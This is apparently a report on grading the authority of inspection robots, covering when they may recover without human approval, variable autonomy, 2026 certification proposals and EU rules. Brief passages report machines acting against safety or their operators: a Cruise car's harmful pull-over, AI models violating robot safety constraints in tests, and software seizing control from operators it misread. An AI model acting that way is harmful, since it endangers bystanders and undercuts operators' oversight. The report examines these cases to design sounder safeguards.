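Operators of Grade 4 robots can get very little practice. If four robots get into ten difficult situations a shift, the operator of Grade 2 robots deals with all ten. If Grade 4 robots resolve 98 per cent of them, the operator handles only one every five shifts, and would be least skilled when the work is hardest.

This argument is an inference, because none of the experiments on trust described here followed operators long enough to measure a loss of skill. Nobody knows how quickly the operator of an inspection robot would get worse at steering round a ramp. The loss probably also differs between skills. An operator may still remember how to drive the robot after a month but be slow to work out why a recovery has failed.

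How much practice operators get can also distort their trust. People in Desai and colleagues' first experiment tied their trust to their own actions, so an operator who has lost confidence at the controls may leave a failing robot in charge because taking over seems worse. That could be the right decision if the operator has become less reliable than the robot.

A company can test for this with regular drills in which operators take over a simulated robot in a situation from the fleet's records. The drills should include cases in which the robot was right and the best response was to leave it alone. Otherwise the drills will replace misuse with disuse, because operators will learn to take over whenever the robot calls them.

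## Deciding how much authority the robot gets

The organisation that runs a robot has to decide beforehand what the robot may do without asking, while operators decide from minute to minute how far to rely on it. The hardest part of the organisation's decision is whether to allow Grade 4, recovery without prior approval.

### The argument for Grade 4

The argument applies to one hazard at a time and has four premises:

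1. A person cannot respond in time.
2. The robot's risk estimate is good enough in this situation.
3. At least one available recovery leaves matters no worse.
4. The organisation can limit the robot's authority and withdraw it.

People are too slow to respond to some hazards, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* leaves many collisions and losses of balance to automatic protection. But a shortage of time is often a design choice. Halving the inspection robot's speed gave its operator enough time in most handovers, so a company could slow the robot down instead of giving it more authority. To show that time is really too short, the company would have to measure how long its operators take under their normal workload, including the slowest of them, with the robot moving as slowly as the job allows. That would prove only that some automatic response is needed. It could be a fixed response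 such as braking, which is much easier to test. To justify grade 4, the company would also have to show that no single response suits every case.

The robot's risk estimate only needs to be precise enough to lead to the right action. A robot that should retreat at any risk above 1.6 per cent makes the same choice whether it puts the risk at 10 per cent or at 40. But robots most need recoveries at the edge of their operating envelope, where they have the least data for estimating risk. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, cite tests by Google DeepMind in which every major general-purpose AI model violated safety constraints at least 30 per cent of the time when it had to combine a particular robot's limits with physics and images. The tests used models from 2025, such as GPT-5, and newer ones may do better. A company could address this concern by comparing the robot's estimates with actual outcomes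 for the specific hazard and site.

A recovery can look harmless to the robot and still do harm, as the Cruise car's pull-over did, because the robot judges the recovery and the danger from the same picture of its surroundings. The best evidence would come from many paired trials, in which engineers start the robot twice from the same situation, once with its chosen recovery and once with the fixed response. Some trials should include a false sensor reading. A short series can miss rare but serious harm. For example, a recovery that prevents 5 units of harm in 99 cases out of 100 and causes 600 in the other does more harm than good, but there is about a 60 per cent chance that the harmful case would not appear in 50 trials.

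Withdrawing authority usually protects against the next accident rather than the present one. Waymo's freeway restriction in May, for example, did not protect the road crews its cars had already passed. This premise also conflicts with the one about time, because a person with less time to respond is less likely to stop a recovery that is going wrong. The limits therefore have to work without human intervention. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for inspecting nuclear plants in which a safety system runs alongside the robot's control system and is physically separate from it. Gill-Lakhowal's test for factory robots, which withdraws their authorisation at random moments, would also show whether such limits work.

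### The case for a person's decision

If a robot injures someone, the victim and the courts will want to hold somebody responsible, most obviously the named person who approved the action. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on that operator if they had only four seconds and one camera image to go on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against holding only the component that made the final visible error responsible, since design, hardware, supervision and management may all have contributed, and the same reasoning applies to an operator who made the last decision.

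People can also be accountable for granting authority. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that the more freedom a software agent has, the more its failures come from the goals, constraints and policies that people set beforehand, and that the organisation that delegated the authority answers for them. Applying this kind of accountability to a robot requires a log of what it estimated, what it was allowed to do and what it did.

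Unusual situations are another reason to keep a person involved, because people know things that no model includes, such as when someone last hosed down the ramp. However, a robot has to recognise that a situation is unusual before it can ask about it, and conditions in which robots fail are often hard on people too. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers in protective suits steered robots for many hours with only brief training. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) notes that these robots had various autonomous functions, but a lack of trust kept people from using them.

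The case for asking an operator first seems clearest when an act is irreversible. Zheng and colleagues contrast an AI agent that changes a program's source code, which a programmer can undo, with one that sends irreversible commands to an industrial chemical process. A short delay is worth accepting to avoid a permanent mistake. But waiting can also have irreversible results, as when a robot is about to fall off a gantry. A hurried operator may also approve the mistake.

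These considerations can be combined in a single comparison. The robot should decide alone when

A < W + B,

where A is the expected harm if the robot decides at once, W is the expected harm from waiting for a person, and B is the expected harm from what the person then decides. Accountability is not in the formula, so an organisation may still want a person to decide when the two sides are close.

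### Tipping, a weak radio link and an unknown pipe

The table applies the comparison to the inspection robot. The figures are invented, but the differences between the rows are realistic.

| Situation | A: robot decides | W: waiting | B: person decides | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has begun to tip on a ramp | 5 | 45 | 0 | 4 |
| The radio link is weakening | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| The radio link is gone | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
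| The robot is to cut a pipe of unknown contents | 50 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A robot that has begun to tip has perhaps a second and a half to recover. If it lowers its arm or backs down at once, it has a 10 per cent chance of falling, and if it waits for an operator's answer, it has a 90 per cent chance. A fall counts as a loss of 50 units. All four premises for letting the robot act on its own hold reasonably well here. No operator is fast enough, engineers understand the physics of tipping, and a fixed response would sometimes be wrong because the right recovery depends on where the arm is and what is behind the robot. The company can also limit the robot's authority to a few seconds of slow movement down the slope, and allow it only when a sensor shows that nobody is standing there.

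While the radio link is only weakening, the operator can still answer and may have useful information, such as where the nearest relay is. Once the link is lost, nobody can answer the robot or withdraw its authority, so its limits have to be on board. For example, it might retrace its recorded route for at most 50 metres and then stop for good. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that is meant to retrace its path and land after losing its signal. Its developers had to allow for it hitting something on the way back or even causing an explosion. Farrell and colleagues also describe a French Army challenge for teams of people and robots, where it is still an open question how to guarantee safe backtracking after a loss of communication.

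Unlike on the ramp, nothing gets worse while the robot waits at the pipe. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure the pipe is empty, and cutting a full one would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm of cutting is then 50 units. A person can look at the plant's drawings or have someone drain the pipe, which takes a few minutes and leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. To match that, the robot would have to be 99.8 per cent sure. Checking that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1,500 similar pipes without a mistake, more than a robot is likely to encounter in one plant.

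Even here, permission to start the cut is separate from permission to stop it. If liquid appears, the robot should stop the saw without asking but leave the blade in place until a person has looked, because pulling the blade out could make the leak worse.

If a company sets one grade of authority for the whole robot instead of one for each hazard, the robot will either be allowed to cut unknown pipes without asking or need approval before it can stop itself from falling.

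### Changing the grade during operation

The right grade can change within seconds, as the radio link shows. A robot has *variable* or *adjustable autonomy* if its level of autonomy can change while it works. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers, distinguishes systems in which only the operator can change the level, systems in which only the software can, and *mixed-initiative* systems in which either can. Designers can also fix the changes in advance, for instance by assigning a level to each part of a task. Reinmund and colleagues think this is useful in safety-critical work because designers can define exactly when the robot acts on its own, although it makes the system less flexible.

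Chiou and colleagues compared some of these arrangements in experiments modelled on disaster response. A remote operator could either steer the robot by hand or click on a map and let it drive there. Operators who could switch between the two modes navigated better than those restricted to one. A simulation also tested a mixed-initiative version, in which software monitored the robot's progress and could switch modes itself. With this version, operators navigated better still, reported less workload and did better on a second task that involved mentally rotating objects.

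On the physical robot, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control, and the software had too little context to determine when a switch made sense. For example, an operator might creep past an obstacle on purpose, and software that measures only progress could treat the slow pace as a sign of trouble and take over.

The simplest rule for such disagreements is that the person decides. Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*, used this rule for a powered wheelchair that 16 people without motor impairments drove through obstacle courses. It suits a wheelchair, whose user may lose independence if the machine helps too much. On the inspection robot, it could let a startled operator undo a tipping recovery halfway through. A better rule might be that either the operator or the robot can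 bring the robot to a safe state, only the operator can give it more authority, and neither can switch off the independent safety system. The robot would ignore the joystick during the two seconds of a tipping recovery, and its operators would have to know this beforehand.

Lowering the robot's grade can increase risk. If the software drops the robot from Grade 4 to Grade 3 on ramps while the operator is busy elsewhere, neither the robot nor the operator can act in time. Any reduction in authority therefore needs a matching restriction on what the robot does, such as keeping off ramps until the operator is free.

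Miller and colleagues' wheelchair also shows how to prevent rapid switching between levels of help. The software gave more help when the nearest obstacle had been closer than 0.65 m for over three seconds, and less when it had been farther than 0.75 m for over three seconds. Between those distances, it left the level unchanged. Even so, the level changed about 11 times per trial, including changes that participants requested. A three-second delay would also take up much of the eight seconds before the ramp, so the inspection robot should apply protective changes at once and delay only when reversing them.

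The study mainly aimed to find which signals best predict when the level should change. The most informative signals measured the interaction between the person and the software, such as the difference between their steering commands. Adding the distance to obstacles improved the predictions very little. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that something needs to change, but it does not show whether the person or the software is right.

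Software could instead predict whether the robot or the operator will do better. *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots* (Braun, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that simulates the next five seconds with different divisions of control and picks the one that keeps the robot in the best condition. In a simulated test with a noisy laser scanner, a distracted operator and a faulty controller, it gave control to whichever side the problem affected less. But a real operator's distraction is much harder to predict than in this test, where the operator was a mathematical model given to the program in advance, along with the location of the rough ground.

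Most of the evidence on variable autonomy has similar limits. Of the 28 experiments with human operators in Reinmund and colleagues' review, half took place in virtual environments and the rest in physical settings that were mostly artificial, such as indoor obstacle courses. Eleven recruited students from the researchers' own universities, and five used members of the research team. The studies also focused on operators and left out bystanders, who are most at risk when a robot chooses the wrong recovery.

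### Proposals from 2026

Several proposals from 2026 offer organisations procedures for setting a machine's authority. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rate a software agent twice. Its capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what it can do and limits how much autonomy it may be given. Reviewers then choose its allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, according to the possible damage, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where the agent does only single tasks that a person starts, the company should redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. They demonstrated the procedure on one data-engineering agent in use at the company, whose autonomy they deliberately kept below the level it was capable of. The demonstration shows that reviewers can apply the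 procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure prevents accidents, and it provides little evidence about robots.

*ARC*, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, is a proposal for robots. It calls for a safety test of the AI model, an independent assessment of the whole robot, and an authorisation that covers one robot, one type of task and one site. Autonomy runs from A0, remote control, to A5, which no robot can currently qualify for. The type of human contact caps it:

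| Contact that the task requires | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|
| None, or only being near people and interacting with them | No cap from contact alone |
| Physical assistance | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical procedures on the body | A1, with the robot as an instrument of staff |

Other caps depend on how the robot learns. One that keeps learning on site can reach A3 at most, because after a month it may behave differently from the robot that passed the assessment. If a robot's later results no longer meet its conditions, its authorisation is suspended and its autonomy drops by one level automatically.

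Contact is a poor measure of danger for the inspection robot. Cutting the unknown pipe requires no human contact, so the contact rule would not limit the most dangerous thing the robot does. *ARC* also prescribes a fixed sequence after any problem: the robot secures what it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. Withdrawing can itself cause harm, as it did when the Cruise car withdrew before anyone had checked underneath it.

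To move up to A3 in a care home, for instance, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently, a robot that needs them at twice the permitted rate would still pass about 41 per cent of the time, and a robot at four times the rate would pass about 9 per cent of the time. Four hundred hours is also too short to learn much about rare injuries. Even if no injuries occur in that time, the true rate could be as high as about one every 130 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated their thresholds. Their paper had not been peer reviewed when they published it in September, and the scores in its example of a meal-delivery robot are made up. They also work for Wybe Labs, which developed two of the proposal's three parts.

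*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0 to T5. They grade the evidence for a claim about a robot in a particular task and setting, so the same robot can have different levels for different tasks. The weakest safety-critical aspect limits the robot's level, so an excellent AI model cannot make up for a missing fallback. The step from T3 to T4 resembles the step to Grade 4. At T3 the robot may still rely on timely help from a person, but at T4 it must handle foreseeable failures by itself. A robot moves down when its evidence goes out of date, its monitoring fails or an incident remains unexplained. The levels are an analytical tool rather than a certification scheme, and the paper leaves numerical thresholds to later standards.

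Like the four grades, all three proposals separate permission from ability and make permission depend on the situation. None includes a trial showing that robots following its rules cause less harm.

### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The Act does not require them to approve every recovery, so it does not rule out Grade 4. Eide and Holt point out that a robot isn't high-risk merely because it works near people.

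An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The robot's classification under the Act determines which date applies, if either does.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is more specific about moving machines. Autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that informs a person remotely and alerts them to dangers that need their intervention, which makes something like Grade 2 a legal minimum. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive, so a company that wants its robot to drive back after losing its radio link would need legal advice on whether the retreat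 counts as operating. The regulation also requires that a machine whose behaviour changes through learning stay within its defined task and movement space.

ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, is not a law, although contracts and regulators may rely on it. As Eide and Holt describe it, the standard covers physical safety, such as collision forces, emergency stops and limits on movement. It does not test whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority. A robot could therefore meet the force limits and stop correctly when someone presses the emergency stop, but still start cutting a pipe it should have asked about.
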